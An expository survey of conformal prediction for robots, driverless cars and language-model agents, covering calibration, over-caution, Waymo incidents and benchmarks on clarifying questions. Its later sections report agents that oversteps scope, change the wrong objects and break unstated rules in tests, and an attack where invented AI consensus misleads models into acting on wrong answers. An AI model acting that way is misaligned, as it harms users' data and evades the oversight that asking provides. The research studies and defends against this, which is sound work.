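Here $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets the distance at which they begin to make room for each other, and $a$ is just below 1. With $a=0.99$, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same spot and nearly 1 if they are far apart. This makes futures with collisions very unlikely, so in the probable ones everybody moves aside a little. The robot follows its own part of the most probable future.

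Trautman tested this in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, in a study of 488 runs. At nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version.

Excessive caution can make a robot dangerous as well as slow. In one run, the robot swerved so far to make way for people that it hit a wall. A robot that stops suddenly is also an obstacle, and the people behind it may not expect it to stop.

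Assuming that everyone will give way is no better, because it makes the robot overaggressive, as Trautman warns. The joint model gives neither side priority. If someone doesn't move aside, the robot's observations gradually outweigh its expectation that they will cooperate, and it goes around them.

This is a model of people, though, so it has no distribution-free guarantee. Lindemann and colleagues left interaction out of their planner partly because existing methods that modelled it had no quantifiable safety guarantees. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) instead predicts where the robot would freeze or obstruct people and steers it away early. This reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult tests, but it works only when there is a way around the crowd.

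### Regions that are larger than necessary

Some caution has nothing to do with crowds. It comes from regions that are larger than the coverage target requires.

Splitting the allowed error rate over the steps of a path makes the prediction regions larger than the target requires. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, using simulated pedestrians, 20 steps and a 95% target. The regions contained the whole path 99.45% of the time, so they missed about a ninth as often as the target allowed.

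Cleaveland and colleagues instead give each step a weight $w_t$ and score a path by its largest weighted error:

$$S=\max_t\, w_t\,\|Y_t-\hat Y_t\|.$$

If the threshold is $q$, the radius at step $t$ is $q/w_t$. Suppose large errors are around 0.1 metres at the first step and 0.5 metres at the last. With weights of 5/6 and 1/6 and a threshold of 0.1, the radii are 0.12 and 0.6 metres. An unweighted worst-step score would give a radius of about 0.6 metres at both steps.

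The team used 50 calibration paths to find the weights that minimise the threshold, and the other 596 to compute the threshold itself. Over 100 random splits of the data, average coverage was 95.58%, and the regions were much smaller than those produced by splitting the error rate.

The relative improvement was smaller for predictions of a simulated fighter jet's altitude. The researchers attribute this to the pedestrian errors having longer tails (more extreme values), which enlarge the regions most when designers split the error rate.

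Drawing one region around several distinct intentions wastes even more space. Suppose a pedestrian is heading for one of two doors 3 metres apart, and their final position at either door is uncertain by 0.5 metres. Two discs cover

$$2\times\pi\times 0.5^2\approx 1.6\ \text{square metres}.$$

A single disc that contains both needs a radius of $1.5+0.5=2$ metres, so it covers

$$\pi\times 2^2\approx 12.6\ \text{square metres}.$$

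The single disc has eight times the combined area of the two small discs, and most of it is space where the person won't be. A robot that has to stay half a metre from the person can drive between the two small discs through a lane 1 metre wide. With the single disc, it has to stay 2.5 metres from the midpoint between them.

Designers can get a region with several parts by changing the score. The predictor names several candidate positions $\hat y_k$, and the score is the distance to the nearest one:

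$$s(x,y)=\min_k\|y-\hat y_k(x)\|.$$

A threshold of 0.5 metres then produces a disc around each candidate. Coverage still holds because it holds for any score. But if the predictor overlooks a third door and more than a share $\alpha$ of people use it, all the discs have to grow until they reach some of those people. Adding more candidates can guard against this, but each one adds another disc.

In the dining-hall study, the planner without cooperation was unsafe twice as often as the basic cooperative version, and more than three times as often as the version that considered several goals per person. Considering several goals therefore cut unsafe behaviour by about a third compared with the basic cooperative version. The study didn't use conformal regions, so the result supports separating the goals but doesn't show how much space a conformal planner would save.

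Worst-case margins also make the planner cautious. The planner's margin allows for the whole prediction error bringing the person closer to the robot. If a robot always passes behind people, only those who lag behind their predicted position come closer than expected, so designers could calibrate on the lag alone. If the errors are Gaussian and equally likely in both directions, the 95% margin shrinks from 1.96 to 1.64 standard deviations. The robot must then always pass behind, because a planner that chose the side each time could be exposed to errors in both directions.

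Finally, the error rate $\alpha$ may be lower than the task requires. If position errors follow a circular Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction, the radius of the prediction region is $\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\alpha}$. Lowering $\alpha$ from 5% to 0.01% increases the radius from about $2.4\sigma$ to $4.3\sigma$ and triples the area. The increase would probably be larger for real pedestrians, who occasionally turn round or start running.

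### Sets designed for the decision

The smallest set isn't always the most useful one, because making a set smaller can mean leaving out an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, ask which sets are best for a risk-averse decision-maker. They start from a utility $u(a,y)$, which measures how good action $a$ is if the outcome is $y$. The decision-maker picks an action $a(x)$ and states a certificate $\nu(x)$, a level of utility that the action should reach. The certificates have to be right often enough:

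$$P\big(u(a(X),Y)\ge \nu(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The aim is to make the average certificate as high as possible.

The main example is medical. Doing nothing is worth 10 if the patient is healthy and 0 if the patient has COVID-19. Quarantine is worth 2 and 10 in those cases, and further tests are worth 4 and 8. If the prediction set contains both conditions, the worst case is 0 for doing nothing, 2 for quarantine and 4 for tests. The max-min rule picks the action with the best worst case, which is further tests, with a certified utility of 4.

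Someone who maximises expected utility may choose differently. If the calibrated probability of COVID-19 is 10%, doing nothing has an expected utility of 9 and testing has 4.4. Testing out of caution therefore loses more than half of the expected utility for this patient.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, if the set is all the decision-maker knows and $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the max-min rule is the best response to the worst distribution that the coverage allows. They also prove that using well-designed sets loses no certified utility. The proof starts with the best possible policy and its certificates, and defines $C(x)$ as the set of all outcomes for which the policy's utility is at least its certificate. By the condition above, these sets have coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. The max-min rule applied to them certifies at least as much utility as the original policy.

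Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), builds such sets from a model's estimated probabilities and tunes one number on calibration data. Poor probability estimates reduce the utility but not the coverage.

In a test on chest X-rays in four categories, a method that maximised expected utility with calibrated probabilities chose to do nothing in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. RAC with $\alpha=0.02$ reduced this to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. In a test on film recommendations, RAC with $\alpha=0.05$ recommended 75% fewer films that users had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, and average utility fell by 15%. RAC achieved higher average utility than the other conformal methods in both tests.

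The theory assumes exchangeable data, a known utility function, and outcomes that don't depend on the action. The last assumption is reasonable for an X-ray but not for a pedestrian who reacts to the robot. The team wrote the medical utilities with help from AI and left open the question of what happens when the utilities are wrong.

The guarantee also holds only on average, and it ignores how bad the failures are. Suppose 90% of patients are certainly healthy, and the other 10% are equally likely to be healthy or to have COVID-19. With $\alpha=0.05$, doing nothing for anyone is an optimal policy. It reaches the maximum utility of 10 for 95% of patients, which is enough to certify 10 for everybody, but every patient with COVID-19 goes untreated. With $\alpha=0.02$, the optimal policy is to test 60% of the uncertain patients.

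Kiyani and colleagues suggest extending the method to guarantees that hold for each group, true condition or action. In this example, a guarantee for each true condition would rule out the policy of doing nothing.

### Choosing the error rate

A 95% guarantee sounds strict, but a delivery robot might meet 1,000 people in a few days. If misses are independent, these are the consequences:

| Coverage per encounter | Expected misses in 1,000 encounters | Chance of no misses | Fewest calibration encounters |
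|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | practically zero | 19 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 999 |
| 99.995% | 0.05 | 95% | 19,999 |

Most misses are harmless, so designers need to know how often a miss leads to harm. The highest acceptable error rate is

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{tolerable rate of harm per encounter}}{\text{probability that a miss causes harm}}.$$

Suppose people would tolerate a scratch in one encounter in 1,000, and one miss in 50 causes a scratch. Then the miss rate $\alpha$ can be at most 5%. If they would tolerate a death in one encounter in 100 million, and one miss in 10,000 is fatal, $\alpha$ can be at most 0.01%. A robot that could cause either harm must meet the stricter limit. The chance that a miss causes harm also depends on the planner, so designers have to measure it again if a new planner drives closer to the edge of the region.

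A robot doesn't always need to use the large region, because a slow collision is less likely to kill. It could use the larger 0.01% region at high speed and the smaller 5% region at walking pace. People leave the larger region in at most 0.01% of all encounters, fast and slow combined, so they would leave it while the robot is moving fast in at most 0.01% of encounters.

Most of this research leaves the error rate $\alpha$ to "the user". That makes sense when a mistake means the robot fetches its owner the wrong soft drink. But a pedestrian never agreed to a delivery robot's error rate, and bears the risk while the company gains from a faster robot. A regulator seems better placed to limit harm to bystanders, preferably stated as injuries per hour or per mile, since few people can judge what 95% coverage means for them. Engineers can then work out $\alpha$ from that limit. The regulator should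 also count the harm robots cause by stopping, or companies will be able to meet the limit with robots that block the road.

### Driverless cars in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has had to make this trade-off on public roads. By June 2025, its cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025). In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), product manager Chris Ludwick said Waymo wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He called the change necessary for expanding in San Francisco.

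US regulators also opened an investigation into Waymo cars that allegedly passed stopped school buses, and schools in Austin reported 19 violations, according to MotorBiscuit. This doesn't show that assertiveness was the cause. These reports don't describe how Waymo's planner handles uncertainty, so they are evidence about the drawbacks of caution in general, not about conformal prediction.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how caution caused trouble during a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The company's robotaxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request a confirmation check first. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that the confirmation requests came in a "concentrated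 spike" and the responses were delayed. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that cars froze and caused traffic jams. Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre, pointed out that some robotaxis blocked one another.

A limit on the average help rate would not have prevented this. Each request may have been sensible, but a shared cause made many cars request help at once, and people can answer only so many requests at a time. Waymo responded with an update that lets the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

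The problems continued in 2026. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that the US road-safety regulator found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, and that Waymo recalled 3,900 cars over how they drove in construction zones.

On 6 November, police on a Californian freeway were holding back traffic while a crew cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars, hesitated, and fell back into line after officers closed the gap. The car needed to recognise that the officers wanted everyone to wait, so making it more or less cautious would probably not have solved the problem.

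## Can coverage be guaranteed for what a user means?

A language-model agent carries out tasks with software, for example by opening files, running commands or filling in web forms. Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up my old files". They might want it to delete files they haven't opened for a year, move those files to an archive, remove duplicates, or sort everything into folders. If the agent wrongly guesses that they want files deleted, they could lose their tax records.

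Conformal prediction requires a list of candidate meanings, a score for each, calibration requests whose meanings are known, and a new request that is exchangeable with the calibration requests. All four are harder to get when requests are open-ended than when a robot chooses from a short list of options.

### Candidates

Nobody can list in advance everything a user might mean, so the agent has to write its own list for each request. If these lists contain the user's meaning 90% of the time, no threshold can reach 95% coverage, because a threshold can only remove options.

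*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) measured this ceiling on factual and ambiguous questions. A language model wrote five clarified versions of each question and answered each version ten times. A program grouped the 50 answers by meaning, and conformal prediction chose which groups to keep. The target was 90% coverage, but actual coverage usually equaled the share of questions with a right answer among the 50. With Qwen3-8B, both figures were 81% on trivia questions and 37% on SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions. Averaged over all datasets, a model four times as large raised the share of questions with a right answer among the samples only from 61% to 66%.

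The ceiling applies to any model. The percentages, though, are only weak evidence of how often a current agent would generate the interpretation a user intends, because the tests used small models and mostly factual questions.

The remedy, which KnowNo used, is to add an option for "something else". When Azizi added such an option and counted it as correct whenever the right answer was missing, coverage rose to 92%. But the program added it to 46% of the questions, and the right answer was missing in only 57% of those cases. An agent like this would often tell users that it might have misunderstood them.

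A program can also try to predict, from the question alone, whether the samples will include the right answer. Suppose the prediction is wrong for a share $\rho$ of the questions it accepts. If designers calibrate on accepted questions, coverage among them satisfies

$$1-\alpha-\rho\ \le\ \text{coverage}\ \le\ 1-\rho.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\rho=0.2$, coverage is between 70% and 80%. In Azizi's tests it averaged 74% on the accepted questions and 65% overall.

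The clarified versions were also meant to distinguish ambiguity in the request from gaps in the model's knowledge. If the answers differ between versions, the request is presumably ambiguous and the agent should ask. If they differ within one version, the model probably lacks knowledge, and asking the user won't help. In practice, the measure of ambiguity ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one only 53–63% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

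*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) states conditions under which a set of clarifications represents all the answers a particular model could realistically give. Such a set would still omit any meaning the user has in mind that none of those answers reflect.

### Scores

KnowNo used the probability the model gave each option's letter. Some companies don't expose these probabilities, which are also less useful for free text. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct answer can take many equivalent forms, and nobody can add up the probabilities of all of them.

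An alternative is to sample many answers and count. Suppose the agent interprets the request 50 times:

| Meaning | Samples | Share of samples in more common groups |
|---|---|---|
| Delete files not opened for a year | 30 | 0 |
| Archive them | 12 | 0.60 |
| Remove duplicates | 6 | 0.84 |
| Sort everything into folders | 2 | 0.96 |

The last column can serve as the nonconformity score. If calibration gives a threshold of 0.85, the set contains the first three meanings. Azizi's method starts from this score and enlarges the sets for questions whose answers vary more. Designers can also ask a language model to rate each candidate.

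Counting the meanings in a set requires a program that groups answers with the same meaning. "Move the old files to the archive" and "move the old files to the bin" differ by one word. If the program groups them together, the set may appear to contain a single meaning, and the agent may then throw the files away without asking. This wouldn't count as an error under the guarantee if the user's meaning was somewhere in that group.

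Scores also depend on wording. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, note that "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city serves as France's capital?" can produce different prediction sets. Average coverage can still be on target, but a user would be surprised if an agent asked before acting on one wording and not the other.

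Xin and colleagues generate several paraphrases of each question and average the scores across them. The probabilities come from a small classifier that reads the language model's internal states. On seven multiple-choice datasets, the prediction sets were up to two to four times smaller than with the model's raw probabilities. Most of that reduction came from the classifier, while the paraphrases made the sets more stable.

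If the new questions have been reworded but the calibration questions have not, the guarantee also requires that paraphrasing a paraphrase give the same distribution of wordings as paraphrasing the original. This is plausible for small changes of phrasing but less so for users' requests, because a user's wording can indicate what they want. Someone who says "get rid of my old files" probably doesn't want them archived.

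### Labels

The calibration data have to record what each user meant, and often an annotator decides. If the annotator writes "delete" because most people would mean that, the guarantee covers "delete". Let $L$ be the recorded meaning and $M$ the one the user had in mind. Then

$$P(M\in C)\ \ge\ P(L\in C)-P(L\ne M).$$

If the sets contain the recorded meaning 95% of the time and the record is wrong for 10% of requests, the guarantee for what users meant is only 85%. More data from the same annotators won't improve this guarantee. Designers can estimate how often the record is wrong by asking some users what they meant and comparing their answers with the annotators' labels.

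Users' own answers make better labels, but a user may say "delete" because they have forgotten that the folder contains their tax records. Asking after the agent has finished would catch this mistake, but the label would then also depend on how well the agent did the job.

### Asking until the request is clear

Sometimes one clarifying question isn't enough. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a general framework for conformal guarantees on generated text and images, including a guarantee that a chatbot has asked enough questions before it answers.

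They used ClariQ, a dataset of conversations that start with an ambiguous question. After each of the user's replies, GPT-4o condensed the conversation into a single question and rated its clarity from 0 to 1. The chatbot answers as soon as the rating exceeds a threshold, and otherwise asks again. Calibration finds the lowest threshold at which the chatbot would have asked enough in a sufficient share of past conversations. With 158 calibration conversations and a 90% target, it must have asked enough in at least

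$$\lceil 0.9\times 159\rceil=144$$

of them.

This guarantee covers the conversation as a whole, so the turns within it can depend on one another. Results on the 158 test conversations roughly matched the guarantee. The chatbot asked more questions when the target was higher, but it didn't always ask the maximum number.

But the conversations were easier than real ones. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues removed those with replies such as "I don't know", which left 316 of 498. They counted a question as clear only at the final turn, and every conversation became clear by then, so a chatbot that kept asking was certain to succeed eventually, as the guarantee requires. Real users may give up or not know what they want. The chatbot's questions were also fixed in advance, so the test covered deciding when to stop asking but not choosing what to ask.

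*Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction sets to choose which question to ask the user. For each possible question, the method estimates the average size of the prediction set after the user answers, then asks the question with the smallest average. In the file example, "May I delete anything?" would leave two of the four meanings whatever the answer, while "Do you mean the Downloads folder?" might leave all four.

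The usual criterion for such choices is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Computing it from a language model's own probabilities gives poor results when the model is overconfident. Set size provides an upper bound on the true entropy that doesn't rely on those probabilities being accurate:

$$H(Y\mid X)<\lambda_\alpha+(1-\alpha_N)\log \mathbb{E}|C(X)|.$$

Here $\alpha_N=\alpha-1/(N+1)$ for $N$ calibration examples, and $\lambda_\alpha$ depends on the error rate and the number of possible answers.

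Chan and colleagues tested the method on a game in which one copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had to guess which of 20 animals another copy was thinking of. These are the averages over five runs when the questioner could ask anything:

| How the questioner chose | Replies | Questions asked | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | yes or no | 11.4 | 31% |
| Set size | yes or no | 11.9 | 37% |
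| Planning several questions ahead | yes or no | 13.6 | 57% |
| Entropy | free text | 10.0 | 65% |
| Set size | free text | 10.6 | 83% |

Set size did better than entropy with free-text replies, but with yes-or-no replies the difference was within the variation between runs. In a second test, a simulated doctor questioned a simulated patient before answering an exam question. Set size led to more correct answers than entropy in internal medicine and paediatrics but not in neurology, where only 36 cases were available for calibration.

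The conformal guarantee doesn't cover the specific sequence of questions that the method selects. With 85 possible questions, there are more than 600,000 ordered sequences of three, too many to calibrate separately. Chan and colleagues therefore calibrate on random sequences of each length, so coverage holds on average over those sequences. But the method doesn't select questions at random; it selects those expected to shrink the set most. The researchers leave a guarantee for the selected sequence to future work.

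Set size also gives every meaning equal weight. Asking whether to sort files by date or by name may shrink the set as much as asking whether to delete them.

### Declining to answer

An agent can also decline when it is unsure. In the method of Xu and colleagues, designers choose the share of questions, $1-\alpha$, that the model should answer, and calibration finds the matching threshold on an uncertainty score. The answers it gives are then correct with a probability of at least

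$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+1/(n+1)}\cdot\frac{c}{n}.$$

Here $c$ of the $n$ calibration answers were correct, and $1-\beta$ is the share of correct answers that the threshold is guaranteed to let through. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 calibration questions right, and the threshold lets through half of all answers but 75% of the correct ones. The bound is then $0.75/0.501\times 0.6$, or about 90%.

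The designers choose how often the model answers, and its accuracy then depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The score combines the model's confidence in its wording with internal signals of how much stored knowledge shaped the answer. On average across six datasets, 75% of the answers the model gave were correct, a higher share than with any of the methods compared.

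The bound is slightly too optimistic, because it is computed as if $c/n$ were the model's true accuracy. This estimate is typically off by 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 examples, and by about 5 points with 100 examples. A bigger problem for intentions is that an agent may be very confident about how to delete old files without having considered that the user wants to keep them.

### What breaks exchangeability

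A threshold set using opening requests doesn't apply to a later request like "now do the same with my photos", whose meaning depends on what came before. The agent's actions also change later inputs. Once it has archived half the folder, "old files" refers to whatever is left. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that better calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration over a whole run, because later steps depend on the agent's earlier decisions.

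When a company updates its model, the new model also gives different scores to the same requests, so the old threshold no longer applies. This is one of the easier failures to repair, since what past users meant hasn't changed and designers can run the old requests through the new model. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tests a method for limiting errors while a model is still learning, using 10,300 rounds of live training. The method relies on an automatic verifier to check answers, and no such verifier exists for what a user meant.

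Users change too, as they learn which phrasings work. Agents also read web pages, documents and messages written by other people, some of whom may want to mislead the agents.

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured how much such text can lower coverage. They calibrated four small open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. Then they showed the models the same questions along with an invented conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the other agents disagreed with one another or were right, coverage rose slightly.

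An attacker can do more harm by choosing which questions to attack. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and attacked only the 10% of questions on which it reported the least confidence. An attacker can pick out these questions without knowing the right answers. Coverage on them fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so a team that monitored overall coverage could easily miss the larger drop.

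They also tested the rule of acting when only one option is left and asking a person otherwise. On questions where the invented conversation had changed the combined system's best answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the attacker's answer 12% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested and the most confident beforehand, the figure was 71%, because the false consensus had removed the uncertainty that should have made it ask a person.

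The usual repairs don't work. Reweighting changes nothing because the questions are the same as before, so every weight is 1. With a separate threshold for each model, three of the four models still fell well short of 90% coverage. Calibrating on examples that included the misleading conversations brought average coverage back to 90%, but the system then acted alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack. To calibrate this way, designers would also have to know in advance what the attacker will write.

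### Guarantees for a whole task

Most guarantees for agents apply to single steps. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, add a guard to an agent that operates a phone. The guard estimates the risk of each tap, swipe or text entry before the agent carries it out. Let $\ell_i$ be 1 if calibration action $i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let $s_i$ be its estimated risk. The threshold is the largest $\tau$ for which

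$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i\,\mathbf 1\{s_i\le\tau\}+1\Big)\le\alpha.$$

The agent carries out actions below the threshold. For the others, a second model decides whether to ask the user, reconsider or stop.

Feng and colleagues say that with $\alpha=0.01$, at most 1% of the actions the agent carries out without asking are harmful, but the formula limits those harmful actions to 1% of all *proposed* actions. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions and carries out 200 without asking, ten of the 200 could be harmful, which is 5%.

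Their guard also freezes the user's goal at the start and treats any text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction. This helps against a message such as "send the files to this address", but it may help less against the kind of text Hu and Su used, which contains a false claim rather than an instruction, such as that everyone has agreed these files are useless.

On 150 phone tasks that involved a risk of harm, the guarded agent handled 80% correctly, compared with 44% for the AutoGLM agent without a guard. The harm rate was no lower, at 4.4% with the guard and 3.6% without it. On 150 ordinary tasks, the guard intervened unnecessarily 0.4% of the time.

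A valid limit on the risk at each step gives only a weak guarantee over a long task. If each of 50 steps has at most a 1% chance of harm, the union bound guarantees only that the chance of harm somewhere in the task is at most 50%. Feng and colleagues leave tighter guarantees for long tasks to future work. *CASEL* (2026) checks an agent's actions more closely when a mistake would be more serious. Its threshold for acting without a check held up in tests, but its attempt to budget risk over a whole run relied on an assumption that failed in practice.

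KnowNo avoided this problem by scoring the whole task by its worst step, which requires knowing the correct action at each step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explains that this is difficult for open-ended tasks because many paths lead to success, so only the final outcome has a clear label. For example, an agent could sort the files before or after removing duplicates, and neither order is wrong.

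Predicting the outcome partway through is difficult too. *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that an agent's confidence in the middle of a long research task poorly predicts whether it will succeed, because agents often abandon one line of search for another. It recommends waiting until the end and trying again if confidence is low. That works for research, but not for tasks where the agent may have deleted files by then.

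Whole-run guarantees are more practical if the agent can first try the task without real consequences. In another test of *Conf-Gen*, a web agent attempted tasks such as finding a paper or booking a hotel, and a language model judged whether it succeeded. About 60% of single attempts succeeded. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues could guarantee that a set of complete attempts contained a successful one more than 65% of the time with fewer than two attempts on average, and nearly 80% of the time with more. They suggest running the attempts in a simulation and letting the user choose one. The file agent could work on copies of the folder and show the user two or three results before it changes the originals.

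Designers can also hold the agent and its threshold fixed and test them on whole tasks. If 59 tasks sampled independently from the population the agent will serve all finish without harm, the rate of harm is below 5% per task with 95% confidence. This test doesn't require labels for individual steps, but designers must repeat it whenever the model, the threshold or the users change.

| Scope | Available guarantee | What it depends on |
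|---|---|---|
| One question | The set contains the recorded meaning or "something else" | Requests and surrounding text like those in the calibration data, and the same model |
| A conversation | The chatbot has asked enough before it answers | Whole conversations as calibration examples, and users who eventually make themselves clear |
| One step of a long task | A limit on the share of proposed actions that are harmful and carried out without asking | Steps like those in the calibration data, despite the agent's earlier actions |
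| A whole task, rehearsed | At least one of several attempts succeeds | A realistic simulation, a reliable judge, and a user who picks the right attempt |
| A whole task, carried out once | A limit on the rate of harm for one fixed agent | Enough complete test tasks, and no later changes |

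## Do language-model agents ask when a request is unclear?

KnowNo asks a person whenever a calibrated set contains more than one option. A typical language-model agent has no such rule. The model decides at each step whether to continue or ask the user a question, so how often it asks depends on its training and the software around it.

A request can be unclear in different ways. Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up their old files. The user may want the files archived but not have said so, in which case the agent can find out by asking. The agent may also find a note in the folder that reads "finance records, do not move". The note could come from the user's employer or from a stranger, so the agent needs a rule about authority to work out whose instruction counts. Or the user may never have thought about what should happen to duplicates. The agent then has no decision to predict,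 and a question prompts the user to make one.

Most benchmarks test only whether agents notice missing information. Researchers can build such tests by deleting details from a clear request, so they already know the right answer.

### Models that asked only when told to

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 problems from real software projects. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a short summary that left out details such as code snippets and error messages. Agents then tried to fix the problem with the full description, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user who knew the full description and could answer questions.

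None of the models asked questions unless the prompt told them to, so the third setting required it. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full description. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Asking raised the number of solved problems by up to 74% over the summary alone.

Requiring a model to ask questions doesn't show whether it can recognize when it needs to. When models could choose whether to ask, only Sonnet 4 (89% accuracy) and Sonnet 3.5 (84%) were good at telling vague descriptions from complete ones. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so these figures mainly show how early agents performed.

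Asking helps only if the agent uses the answer. In 19% of the problems, Qwen 3 Coder learned from the user which files to change, then searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52% of those problems and 55% of the others.

### Guessing the target

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied requests where a wrong guess can destroy something, rather than just produce a bad fix as in *Ambig-SWE*. Their benchmark has 69 tasks in software operations, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, keeping the environment and the correct action the same. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or live system. A program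 compared the system before and after each run to see what the agent had changed.

The agents did not need approval for individual actions, so they could involve the user only by asking a question. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

| Software and model | Correct and within scope | Overstepped | Asked | Share of actions that overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
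| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |

The first three columns are shares of all runs, and the last is a share of the runs in which the agent acted. (The paper's abstract gives the range in the last column as a share of all runs, which is a slip.)

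DeepSeek-v4 had more correct runs than any other model, and also more harmful ones, because it nearly always acted. It would rank first on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks. Haiku asked more than 20 times as often, yet when it acted, it overstepped about as often as DeepSeek-v4. If Haiku had asked mainly in the cases it would otherwise have got wrong, its remaining actions should have been safer. Either its questions were poorly targeted, or it is worse at these tasks and asking only made up for that.

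Unclear targets lowered performance the most. When the instruction named a unique target, 68% of actions were correct and within scope, compared with 9% when it gave only a vague reference that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". Vague wording about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the share from 51% to 29%.

The stakes hardly changed how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system. The difference was close to zero for all five agents. Ji and colleagues note that this test is weaker than the others because they compared only two levels of danger.

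Agents seem to ask when there is an obvious question to ask. If three branches match the description, the agent can ask which one the user means. A vague request doesn't give it such a specific question. With Claude Code, Haiku asked more often as the wording of the action got vaguer, up to 63% of runs, but the rate fell to 50% at the vaguest level. A dangerous command also gives the agent no obvious question, because no fact is missing.

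### Breaking rules nobody mentioned

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models (two versions of DeepSeek-v4, two of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3), though not the strongest available at the end of 2026. They combined each model with four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees. The benchmark has 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context (information such as which data source to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may access or change) are ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each pairing of model and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

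Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate what answers would have been worth, the team replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked with the same agent's average result on the complete version:

| What was unclear | Task completed | Rules kept | Both | Both, with questions answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
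| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The agents usually failed to finish when the goal was missing, but when the constraints were missing, they finished as often as usual and broke a rule in every task they finished. This result is partly due to the test's design, because an agent can't follow a rule it hasn't been told, and the designers had placed restricted tools among the ones it could use. But a careful employee who came across someone's credentials might ask before using them, and the agents rarely asked.

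The estimates show roughly how rarely. Let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked and 0 otherwise, $J$ be 1 if the run succeeded, and $F$ be the same agent's success rate on the complete version. The estimated gain is

$$g=\mathbb{E}\big[C\,(F-J)\big].$$

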